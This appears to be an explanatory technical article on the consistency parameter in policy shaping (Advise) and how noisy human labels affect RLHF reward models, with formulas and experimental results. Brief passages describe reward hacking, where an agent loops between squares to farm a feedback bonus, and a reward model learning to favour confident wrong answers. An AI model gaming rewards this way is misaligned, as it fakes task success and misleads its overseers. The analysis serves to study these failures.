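# Policy shaping's consistency parameter and noisy preference labels in RLHF

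## How do policy shaping and reward modelling use human feedback?

Policy shaping and reward modelling both train a computer system on people's judgements of what it does. Policy shaping comes from research on game-playing agents. In *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), a simulated teacher labelled an agent's moves "right" or "wrong", and the agent used the labels as direct evidence about which move was best. Reward modelling is now a standard part of training language models. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second model, trained on their choices, gives each response a score. In both settings, some labels are mistaken. Policy shaping handles mistakes with a single number, the consistency parameter C, which is the assumed probability that a label is correct. Whether this approach also suits preference labels depends partly on how each method uses a label.

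### Learning from reward in Pac-Man

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

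Griffith and colleagues used a version of Pac-Man on a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The state consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and which pellets remain. The agent has four actions, one for each direction. The environment reward is 10 points for each pellet, −1 for each time step, 500 for clearing the board and −500 for losing. Without discounting, an agent that clears the board in twelve steps scores 500 + 20 − 12 = 508. An agent that eats one pellet and dies on the sixth step scores 10 − 6 − 500 = −496, but this total doesn't show which move was fatal.

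The agent keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-term reward that follows each action in each state. This experiment uses Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws samples from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives a probability that each action is the best one. These probabilities form the agent's own policy, which is based only on its experience.

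Such learning can be slow because the large rewards arrive only at the end of a game. A person watching can see immediately that a step towards the ghost was a bad idea, but it is hard to decide how an algorithm should use feedback such as "that was wrong".

### Feedback as reward and feedback as evidence

The older answer is reward shaping, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines as supplementing the task reward with an auxiliary signal. "Right" becomes a positive number, "wrong" becomes the same number with a minus sign, and the algorithm adds it to the points from the game:

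new reward = environment reward + weight × feedback value

In the version that Griffith and colleagues tested, the weight rises when feedback arrives and decays at all other times. Someone has to choose the rise, the decay and the number of points feedback is worth, since "right" has no inherent numerical value. The researchers found the values by trial, using 100 points in Pac-Man but only 1 in Frogger, a game about crossing a road.

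Converting feedback into reward can also let an agent collect points without finishing the task. Suppose that one mistaken "right" label adds 100 points to a step from one square to its neighbour, and that this bonus stays fixed. The agent can step back and repeat the move, losing 2 points for time and gaining 100 on each round trip, so pacing back and forth soon earns more than winning. Griffith and colleagues saw similar behaviour when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. Pac-Man oscillated between adjacent squares until the ghost came near, and in Frogger they had to cut the feedback value to 1 to stop endless loops.

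A known form of shaping rules this out. Bahrpeyma explains that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward is the discounted difference of a fixed "potential", a number attached to each state. The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so a loop adds no reward. However, there is no particular reason to expect a person's labels to fit that pattern.

Policy shaping treats the label as a statement about the action just taken and leaves the reward unchanged. Advise, Griffith and colleagues' algorithm for this, counts the labels for each action in each state. The number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones is the net label count, Δ. Advise then applies Bayes' rule to these counts and the consistency parameter, C, to get a second policy, which gives the probability, based on the teacher's labels, that each action is the best.

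Advise then multiplies the two policies together and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For example, the agent's own experience might give probabilities of 0.4 for moving up, 0.3 for left, 0.2 for down and 0.1 for right, while the labels give 0.7 for left and 0.1 for each of the others. The products are 0.04 for up, 0.21 for left, 0.02 for down and 0.01 for right. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives left a probability of 0.75 and up 0.14. Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources whose errors are independent given the truth. A label adds no reward, so the agent gains no points by repeating the move that received it.

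*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), which later tested the method with 26 people, defends this reading of feedback on psychological grounds. Judging a single move is much easier than giving labels that work as rewards. If a bad move creates a problem and several good moves then limit the damage, the penalty for the bad move must outweigh all the praise that follows, so the teacher has to keep track of the whole game. The paper also cites earlier findings that people give more positive than negative feedback and stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned the task. If praise is treated as reward, correct behaviour therefore loses value just as the agent masters it.

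Policy shaping is not always the right way to interpret feedback. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, survey several algorithms that interpret feedback differently, including one that assumes a teacher judges each action relative to the agent's current skill. They report that, in tests with synthetic feedback, convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumption.

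### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models have no built-in reward for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds one from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked out the approach on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on that function without access to the game's score. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

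Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats their recipe as the canonical one and explains how reinforcement learning terms apply to it. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward is one number for that response. In the standard set-up there is no next state, since a response does not determine the next prompt.

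RLHF begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. It then takes three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Annotators see several responses to one prompt and record which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for some 33,000 prompts. To save time they asked for a ranking of four to nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair yields a preference label.

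2. **Fit a reward model.** The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the score. Training adjusts it until responses that annotators preferred tend to score above the ones they rejected.

3. **Optimise the language model.** The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it, training could push the language model towards odd text that scores well only because the reward model has never met anything like it.

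The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is about 0.82. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

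Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, this loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. A label for A widens the score difference with a strength of 0.18 (one minus the predicted 0.82), while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.82. The label that contradicts the current scores therefore has about four and a half times the influence of the one that confirms them, whether it is correct or a mistake.

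Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best policy for the objective in the third step has an exact formula. They used this formula to express a response's reward in terms of how much more probable the response is under the trained language model than under the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

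### Where the two methods differ

A policy-shaping label judges a single action, whereas a preference label compares two. A label of "right" means that the action was the best one in that state. A preference for response A over response B does not show whether A is good, since both may be poor or both excellent. Because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in quality, no number of comparisons can fix an absolute level of quality. However, people can often make comparisons when they could not judge a single action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of simulated robots with many joints, where it is hard to tell whether one movement was correct but fairly natural to choose the better of two clips.

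Policy shaping also accumulates labels for the same state and action, while reward modelling mostly does not. The Pac-Man board has at most 10,000 states, even ignoring the walls (25 squares for Pac-Man, 25 for the ghost, four directions and four combinations of pellets). An agent that plays hundreds of games returns to many of the same states, and each return can bring another label. If a teacher has marked one move "right" five times and "wrong" twice, Δ is 3, and the two stray labels have little effect.

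In RLHF, by contrast, a pair of responses often gets only one label. Ouyang and colleagues write that most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons". *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four annotations for each comparison in a dataset to imitate typical RLHF data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent annotators for every response, among other criteria, and found that many open datasets failed at least one criterion, some because each annotator had rated a different set of responses. *Whose Gold* (2026) also reports that preference datasets with separate labels from several annotators are scarce. Rankings don't supply these independent labels, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses all come from one person on one occasion. Ouyang and colleagues found such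 comparisons so strongly correlated that shuffling them into the data as separate examples made the reward model overfit.

A reward model partly compensates for having only one label per pair. One network scores every prompt, so thousands of labels on similar pairs shape the same weights, whereas Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state and shares nothing between them. Pooling labels can average out scattered errors, but it does not provide several votes on one pair, which could help show whether that pair's label was a mistake.

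The Pac-Man agent also learns from the game's points, which don't depend on the teacher's feedback, and its own policy becomes more certain with experience. If the teacher praises a step into the ghost, the agent still loses 500 points each time it follows that advice. Cederborg and colleagues observe that every Q-learning agent eventually learns their boards, though the quality of the teacher's feedback affects the scores along the way. Griffith and colleagues warn, however, that an algorithm that treats its labels as too reliable can still end up with a suboptimal policy, especially when feedback is rare.

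A reward model trained only on preferences has no independent check on its annotators' judgments. If annotators regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will give confident wrong answers high scores, and the language model will learn to produce them. The drift penalty slows this process but does not depend on which answer is correct. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does not expose the problem either if the same kind of annotator supplied them. Developers now have independent checks for some tasks. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Those checks require an answer that can be verified, and developers use preference labels largely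 for qualities that a program cannot mark, such as tone and helpfulness.

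## What does the consistency parameter assume, and what does it compute?

Griffith and colleagues define C as the probability that a piece of feedback is consistent with the optimal policy. Advise uses C to measure how far to trust a single label, and applies Bayes' rule to turn its tally of labels into a probability.

### From labels to a probability

Take one action in one state, with u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. Either the action is good or it isn't. If it is good, each label is "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C, so the labels as a whole have probability C^u × (1−C)^v. If it is bad, the two probabilities change places and the labels have probability C^v × (1−C)^u. (Strictly, both expressions should also include the number of orders in which the labels could have arrived, but that number is the same in both and cancels.)

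Before any labels arrive, Advise gives the two hypotheses equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(good) = C^u (1−C)^v / [C^u (1−C)^v + C^v (1−C)^u]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1−C)^v leaves an expression that depends on the labels only through the net label count, Δ = u − v:

P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8 and a net count of 2, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The answer is the same whether the teacher gave two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones, or twelve "right" and ten "wrong". The second record would be very unlikely for a teacher who is correct four times in five, and a person who saw it might doubt the 0.8. The formula can't account for that doubt, because C is an input that the labels don't change.

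The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the action is good divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds are (C/(1−C))^Δ, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds = Δ × log(C/(1−C))

Each net label adds the same amount, log(C/(1−C)), to the log-odds. This amount is the label's weight, and C is best understood as setting it. At C = 0.8, each net label multiplies the odds by 4, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds in natural logarithms.

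The same weight appears in voting theory. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) starts from a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush about experts who vote on a yes-or-no question. If the experts err independently, each has a known probability p of being right, and both answers are equally likely at the outset, then the rule with the fewest errors is a vote that weights each expert by log(p/(1−p)). Advise applies this rule to one teacher who votes many times.

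| C | Weight of one label | P(good) after 1 net "right" | after 2 | after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The gap between a good and a poor teacher is larger than their weights suggest, because a poor teacher's labels also cancel each other out more often. At C = 0.8, four labels in five move the log-odds 1.39 in the correct direction and the fifth moves them back by the same amount, so the average gain is 0.83 per label. At C = 0.55, the average gain is only 0.02, so the teacher must give about 41 times as many labels to provide the same evidence. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the chance of a wrong verdict still falls exponentially as the total evidence grows, provided the errors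 are independent.

### One best action or several

This formula looks at one action at a time, so praise for moving left has no effect on the probability that moving up is good. In the 2013 experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a second formula, which assumes that exactly one action in each state is best. The hypotheses are now "left is best and the others aren't", "up is best and the others aren't", and so on. Labels on every action count as evidence about all of them:

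P(a is best) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that C is 0.8 and three actions have net counts of 2, −1 and 0. The expression gives 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 for the first action, 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05 for the second and 0.8⁰ × 0.2¹ = 0.2 for the third. Dividing by their sum, 3.45, gives probabilities of about 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06. The first formula gives 0.94, 0.20 and 0.50. The probability of the action with a net count of zero changes most, falling from 0.50 to 0.06 only because the first action has a positive net count.

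The two formulas share the same weight, because the second is proportional to (C/(1−C))^Δ(a). Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) write it in this form in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, the three actions score 4² = 16, 4⁻¹ = 0.25 and 4⁰ = 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same probabilities as before. One more "right" label still multiplies an action's odds by 4, but these are now the odds that it is better than all the other actions.

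An anonymous reviewer of the 2013 paper objected to the move from one formula to the other. The paper first states that whether an action is optimal does not depend on the labels given to other actions, then introduces a formula that relies on those labels. Another reviewer found it too strong to assume that the teacher knows only one optimal action, and asked what would happen if the teacher wavered between two. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise can work under either assumption. They preferred a single best action because each label then carries more information: "a yes to one action is a no to other actions". If a teacher praises several actions, they still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly. Griffith and colleagues also expected that a person with several good options would choose one of them far more often than the rest.

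This reply shows that the formulas don't contradict each other, since they belong to two different models and each is sound under its own assumption. It doesn't address what happens when the single-best model is false. Suppose two moves are equally good, but the teacher has given one a net count of 5 and the other a net count of 3, perhaps because the agent tried the first more often. With C = 0.8, the second formula gives the first move a probability of 0.94 and the second 0.06. This does little harm in Pac-Man, since the agent ends up with a good move either way, but these probabilities are a poor description of two equal options. The 2013 experiments could not reveal this problem because, where a state had several optimal actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward of all but one, which made the assumption true.

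In their 2015 study, Cederborg and colleagues went back to the first formula. They calculated each action's probability separately, multiplied it by the agent's own probability for that action and rescaled at the end. This makes praise much weaker. An action with no labels has a probability of 0.5 and praise can't raise a probability above 1, so praise can at most double an action's chances relative to an unlabelled one. Criticism can still push an action's probability as close to zero as the labels warrant. If the agent has no preference of its own, the three actions in the example come out at 0.57, 0.12 and 0.30, compared with 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06 under the single-best formula. Two methods that are both called policy shaping can therefore produce quite different probabilities from the same labels and the same C.

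### Adding the agent's own experience

The last step is to multiply by the agent's own policy. Suppose that experience alone gives the three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent favours the second. Multiplying these by 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06 and rescaling gives about 0.88, 0.03 and 0.08, so the agent now strongly favours the first.

The 2013 paper takes its multiplication rule from Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), *Combining probabilities*, a technical note for astronomers. The rule in the note also divides by the prior (the probability before any evidence), because if two sources start from the same prior and update it separately, their product contains the prior twice. Plain multiplication works in Advise because the prior is uniform. With three actions, each starts at one third, and dividing all three products by one third makes no difference after rescaling. A designer who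 had reason to think that some moves were better from the start would have to include the division.

One of the 2013 reviewers complained that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable, and suggested using C to correct for this. Griffith and colleagues replied that C already does so. When C is close to 0.5, the labels give every action nearly the same probability, so multiplying by them changes very little. In the example, when C is lowered from 0.8 to 0.55, the second action has the highest probability, 0.41.

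The reply is correct as long as the agent's own probabilities are also well calibrated. Bayesian Q-learning only approximates these probabilities, and the researchers found that it became certain too quickly. An overconfident agent would give good advice too little weight, so they added a separate exploration parameter and tuned it by hand for each game. C is the only parameter in Advise itself, but the complete system has others that affect how much weight the labels get.

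### Consistent with what?

At C = 0.5, a label is as likely to be wrong as right, so its weight is log(1) = 0 and the agent behaves as though it had received no feedback. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a "right" label becomes evidence against the action. At C = 0.2, two net "right" labels leave an action with a probability of only 0.06. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, point out that a teacher who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, provided the algorithm has the correct C. If the true value is 0.2 and the designer has entered 0.8, every label gets a weight of the right size but the wrong sign, so it pushes the agent the wrong way.

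A teacher's labels are therefore always wrong at C = 0, uninformative at 0.5, and always right at 1. Griffith and colleagues define C as strictly between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, a label would have infinite weight, so a single label would settle the question permanently.

Griffith and colleagues say that for any C other than 0.5, a teacher who keeps giving feedback will eventually provide enough information to identify the optimal policy. That passage wrongly describes C as the chance that the human makes a mistake, which is the reverse of the paper's own definition.

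The word "consistency" can also mislead, because C measures how often a teacher agrees with the optimal policy, not how often they repeat their own answers. A teacher who believes that Pac-Man should always head for the nearest pellet might mark such moves "right" even when the ghost is in the way. This teacher never contradicts themselves, yet in those states every label is wrong. A teacher with C = 0.8 whose errors are random, asked twice about the same move, gives the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² for being right twice plus 0.2² for being wrong twice). A teacher with C = 0.2 has the same rate of self-agreement, so the rate alone cannot distinguish a good teacher from one who is usually wrong. Griffith and colleagues add in a footnote that consistency isn't confidence either, whether the human's or the agent's.

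### The assumptions behind a single number

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) remark in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that Advise accounts for human error only "coarsely". Advise represents everything about the teacher with a single number, which requires five assumptions.

1. **The teacher knows the answer.** Griffith and colleagues assume that the human "knows the right answer" and that errors come from "noise in the feedback channel", somewhere between what the person means and what the agent receives.
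2. **C is constant.** It has the same value in every state, for every action and at every point in training. The paper concedes that "a static model" of C may not be enough for real people.
3. **Errors are symmetric.** The teacher is as likely to call a good action "wrong" as to call a bad one "right". Cederborg and colleagues make this explicit by using the same C for good and bad actions.
4. **Labels are conditionally independent.** Once it is settled whether the action is good, one label's being mistaken reveals nothing about whether the next one is. The multiplication step requires the same independence between the labels and the agent's own experience.
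5. **One action is best.** The paper assumes that "the human knows only one optimal action" in each state. The first formula does without this.

The formula treats labels the same way regardless of where the noise enters. A teacher who presses the wrong key one time in five and a teacher who misjudges one move in five both have C = 0.8. However, the source of the error affects whether the other assumptions are believable. A slip of the finger is unlikely to recur on the same move, whereas a false belief about the game will probably produce the same wrong label every time. Cederborg and colleagues note in a footnote that independence is an approximation, because a teacher who misjudges a move may well do so again.

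Late feedback is a different kind of channel noise. One of the 2013 reviewers noted that people may respond only after the agent has taken another action. A label that is correct for the earlier action is then recorded against the later one. Griffith and colleagues left this problem to future work.

Conditional independence is easy to confuse with plain independence. Bailer-Jones and Smith explain the difference with two measurements of a star's brightness. The first measurement helps to predict the second because both are of the same star. But for someone who knows the true brightness, only the instrument's noise remains, and the noise in one measurement doesn't help to predict the noise in the other. Two labels on the same move should likewise tend to agree, because both reflect whether the move is good. The assumption of conditional independence fails when they agree for another reason,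 such as a shared mistake, and the formula then counts the same evidence more than once. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only "truly restrictive" assumption in their voting problem. Their other assumption, that both answers are equally likely at the outset, is easy to correct from data.

A constant C gives labels the wrong weight when the teacher's accuracy varies between states, even if C is right on average. Suppose a teacher is correct 95% of the time in easy states and 55% of the time in hard ones, and half of the labels come from each. The average is 0.75, which gives every label a weight of 1.10. The correct weights are 2.94 in the easy states and 0.20 in the hard ones. After two net "right" labels in a hard state, Advise would compute a 0.90 probability that the action is good, when the correct probability is 0.60. The error is largest in the hard states, where the agent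 most needs help. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating a separate C for each group of states, which could reveal a teacher who becomes unreliable only in certain situations.

The assumption of symmetric errors has a long history in research on crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same items. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls a model with one error rate per worker a "one-coin" model, and a model with a separate rate for each true answer a "two-coin" model. C is a one-coin parameter, so it cannot describe a lenient teacher, who makes more errors on bad actions than on good ones. Suppose a teacher calls 95% of good actions "right", but also 40% of bad ones. A "right" label then multiplies the odds that an action is good by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a "wrong" label divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12, so this teacher's criticism is much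 stronger evidence than their praise. After one label of each kind, the action should have a probability of about 0.17 of being good. Advise returns 0.5 whatever the value of C, because it uses only the net count, which is zero.

Advise also needs a value for C before it receives any labels. Yamagata et al. and Erskine et al. both call this a main limitation of the algorithm and estimate C during training instead. Their methods give each teacher a separate C, so a reliable teacher's labels count more than a careless one's, but they still describe each teacher with a single number.

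## How did a fixed consistency value perform in policy shaping experiments?

Researchers have mostly tested C with simulated teachers, because they can set exactly how often the teacher is wrong and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. But the errors have only the structure the programmer gives them. In the 2013 experiments, each label was wrong at random and independently of the others, as Advise assumes.

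### Simulated teachers in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues first had a person mark the best move in every state. A program then acted as the teacher, labelling the agent's moves by comparing them with this list. C set the probability that a label was correct, and L set the probability that the teacher commented on a move. The ideal teacher commented on every move and was always right (L = 1, C = 1). The moderate teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time (L = 0.5, C = 0.8). A third teacher was always right but commented on only a tenth of the moves, and a fourth commented on every move but was right only 55% of the time.

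The experiments compared Advise with three other methods, all of which turn a label into a number of points. Two of them, Action Biasing and Control Sharing, leave the game's reward unchanged, unlike Reward Shaping. Action Biasing adds a bonus to the agent's estimate of a move's value when the agent chooses a move. Control Sharing sometimes picks the move with the best feedback and otherwise lets the agent choose.

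The table gives each method's average score over 500 runs of 300 games. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than one learning alone, a negative score means the feedback slowed it down, and 1 would be the largest possible gain.

| Game and teacher | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ideal | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Pac-Man, moderate | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
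| Pac-Man, rare but correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Pac-Man, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Frogger, ideal | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Frogger, moderate | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Frogger, rare but correct | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Frogger, 55% correct | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |

(The published table has the values of L and C for the last two teachers the wrong way round. The paper's text attributes the score of −2.87 to reduced consistency, and Advise's scores near zero also fit a teacher whose labels carry almost no evidence.)

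Advise had the highest average in six of the eight comparisons. With the moderate teacher it won clearly in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it came behind both Action Biasing and Reward Shaping, even though it had the correct C. The gap to Reward Shaping is small compared with the spread of the results, but the gap to Action Biasing is harder to attribute to chance. Griffith and colleagues argue that Action Biasing gives feedback too much influence, which happened to help when half the moves were labelled because it pushed the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

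C was most useful with the teacher who was right 55% of the time. Advise gave these labels very little weight and performed about as well as it would have without them, while all three other methods did worse in Pac-Man than an agent learning alone. This comparison favors Advise, because it was given the true C for every teacher, whereas the researchers had tuned the other methods only for the ideal teacher. They checked how much this mattered for Action Biasing by trying feedback values of 0, 500 and 1,000 points. With the 55% teacher in Pac-Man, the best value was 0, which means ignoring the teacher. A designer who knew how poor the teacher was could have chosen that setting, so part of Advise's advantage came from being given the teacher's reliability.

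A larger version of Frogger, with a 6×6 grid, four cars and 33,360 states, gave better evidence for the method itself. With all settings unchanged, an agent using Advise still learned faster than one without feedback, while agents using the rival methods gained almost nothing from feedback. The rival methods' settings control how quickly the teacher's influence fades, so they need new values when a game takes longer to learn. C could stay at 0.8 because it describes only the teacher.

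In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) later tested the same idea where an agent almost never sees the same state twice. They trained a neural network on the labels so that the agent could apply feedback on one state to similar ones. The task was to move a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. The researchers flipped labels at random and gave the algorithm the true C. Averaged over 100 random choices of the other settings, the feedback improved the total reward by 16% when every label was correct and by 4% when 75% were. At 60% correct, performance was 2% lower than without feedback. Only the 16% gain was statistically significant. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account of the same work, reports that after tuning, the gain at 75% correct rose to 15%, which was significant. Knowing C can therefore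 limit the damage from a poor teacher, but it can't make up for labels that contain little information.

### When the assumed value is wrong

A designer who works with real people will rarely know C, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with incorrect values. They used the moderate teacher, whose true C was 0.8, and set Advise's C to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. At 0.55, the agent learned little faster than it would have without feedback, because Advise needed about seven net labels to shift the policy as far as one would have at 0.8.

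In both games, setting the consistency parameter C to 1.0 worked better than setting it to the teacher's true consistency. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is how the agent picks its moves. Advise chooses each move with a probability equal to its estimate that the move is best. Suppose there are four possible moves, the agent has no preference of its own, and one move has a single "right" label. With C = 0.8, that move has a probability of 0.57 of being the best, and the others have 0.14 each. An agent that always took the labelled move would choose correctly 57% of the time, while one that chose in proportion to these probabilities would do so only 39% of the time (0.57² plus three times 0.14²). As the assumed C approaches 1, the agent follows the labels almost every time, so overestimating C removes exploration that this teacher had made unnecessary. The overestimate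 may also have offset the overconfidence of Bayesian Q-learning.

Overestimating the teacher's consistency is riskier when feedback is rare, as Griffith and colleagues warned. If the teacher mistakenly praises a bad move and the agent trusts the label completely, the agent repeats the move on every visit until another label arrives. The wait averages two visits when the feedback probability L is 0.5 and a hundred when it is 0.01. One of the 2013 reviewers had asked for tests with feedback on fewer than 1% of moves, but the lowest rate in the published experiments was 10%.

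The full paper nevertheless recommends using the closest overestimate of C, wording that the same reviewer had proposed. In a shorter version, Griffith and colleagues call the benefit of overestimating slight and advise setting C as close to the true value as possible. The shorter version's advice is safer, because the evidence for overestimating comes from only one level of teacher quality in two small games.

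Yamagata and colleagues found much larger losses, which they describe as severe, when they fixed C at 0.8 and varied the true consistency of a simulated Pac-Man teacher who commented on a fifth of the moves. They also tried eight teachers at once, with true values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent did clearly worse with C fixed at 0.8 for all of them than when it estimated a separate value for each. Some of these teachers were below 0.5, so their feedback was usually wrong, and an agent that assumes 0.8 trusts this feedback when it should reverse it. Overestimating a teacher who is usually right does much less harm, at least when labels are frequent enough for the correct ones to outweigh the wrong ones.

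An agent with no value for C needs a very good teacher. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that learned to clean a table while a trained agent told it which action to take next. They also call this policy shaping, although the teacher gives advice before the action instead of a label after it. The learner didn't weigh the advice by its reliability. With advice on a quarter of the steps, a teacher who was right 75% or 80% of the time gave little or no benefit over learning alone, while one who was right 95% of the time was nearly as useful as a perfect one. More frequent advice from the 75% teacher made results slightly worse. Wrong advice did a lot of harm in this task because it often led straight to a failed state, which ended the attempt. When the advice was poor, learners that followed it only a quarter of the time did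 much better than those that always followed it. Ignoring advice at random is a crude substitute for C because it discards correct advice too.

### Twenty-six human teachers

Cederborg and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers from their campus. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched videos of games the experimenters had played, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond, which should have reduced late feedback. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results came from the labels.

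A Q-learning agent then used the labels while playing 1,000 games. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7, describing such a teacher as significantly flawed but still useful. They didn't try other values or measure how often the volunteers were right. They scored each set of labels by the average quality of the agent's policy over those games. Since the agent eventually learned these boards under every condition, the score mainly reflects how quickly it learned.

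| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected people to be useful but worse than the simulated teacher, but people did better on both boards. The published margins of error for people without special instructions, ±1.08 and ±3.99, are too narrow to show how other people would do, because they were calculated as if the 780 runs were separate samples, although 30 runs share each person's labels. Even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 people, the margins would widen only to about ±6 and ±22, and people would still be ahead.

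People did better than the simulated teacher in this study because the simulated teacher judged moves poorly. It was based on one policy that always won, and it marked any other move as bad. Cederborg and colleagues found that it criticised moves that were part of a different winning strategy. Its advice was sound where only one move would escape the ghost, but elsewhere it discouraged good play. The result shows that a teacher can agree perfectly with one optimal policy and still give many wrong labels, if labels are judged by whether the move is good rather than whether it matches that policy. It doesn't show that people make few mistakes, because the volunteers also had the advantage of recognising several winning strategies.

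The results of the 2015 study by Cederborg and colleagues support the claim that labels from its volunteers speed up learning when Advise assumes C = 0.7. This is narrower than the study's own conclusion that the algorithm's assumptions about people are reasonable, and narrower than the statement in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey that the study validated Advise's explicit model of inconsistent feedback on human trainers. An agent could benefit in the same way if people were right 90% of the time, if they were much better in some states than in others, or if they repeated the same mistakes. Each person judged the same moves twice, because the later videos were mirror images of the earlier ones. But the instructions changed in between, and the paper reports only the agents' scores, not how often people changed their answers.

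### What silence meant

On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves. Advise ignores silence because silence adds nothing to the net label count. Ignoring silence is correct only if people are equally likely to stay silent after good and bad moves. Suppose a teacher comments on 90% of bad moves but only half of the good ones. Silence is then five times as likely after a good move as after a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the move was good by 5, compared with 4 for a "right" label at C = 0.8.

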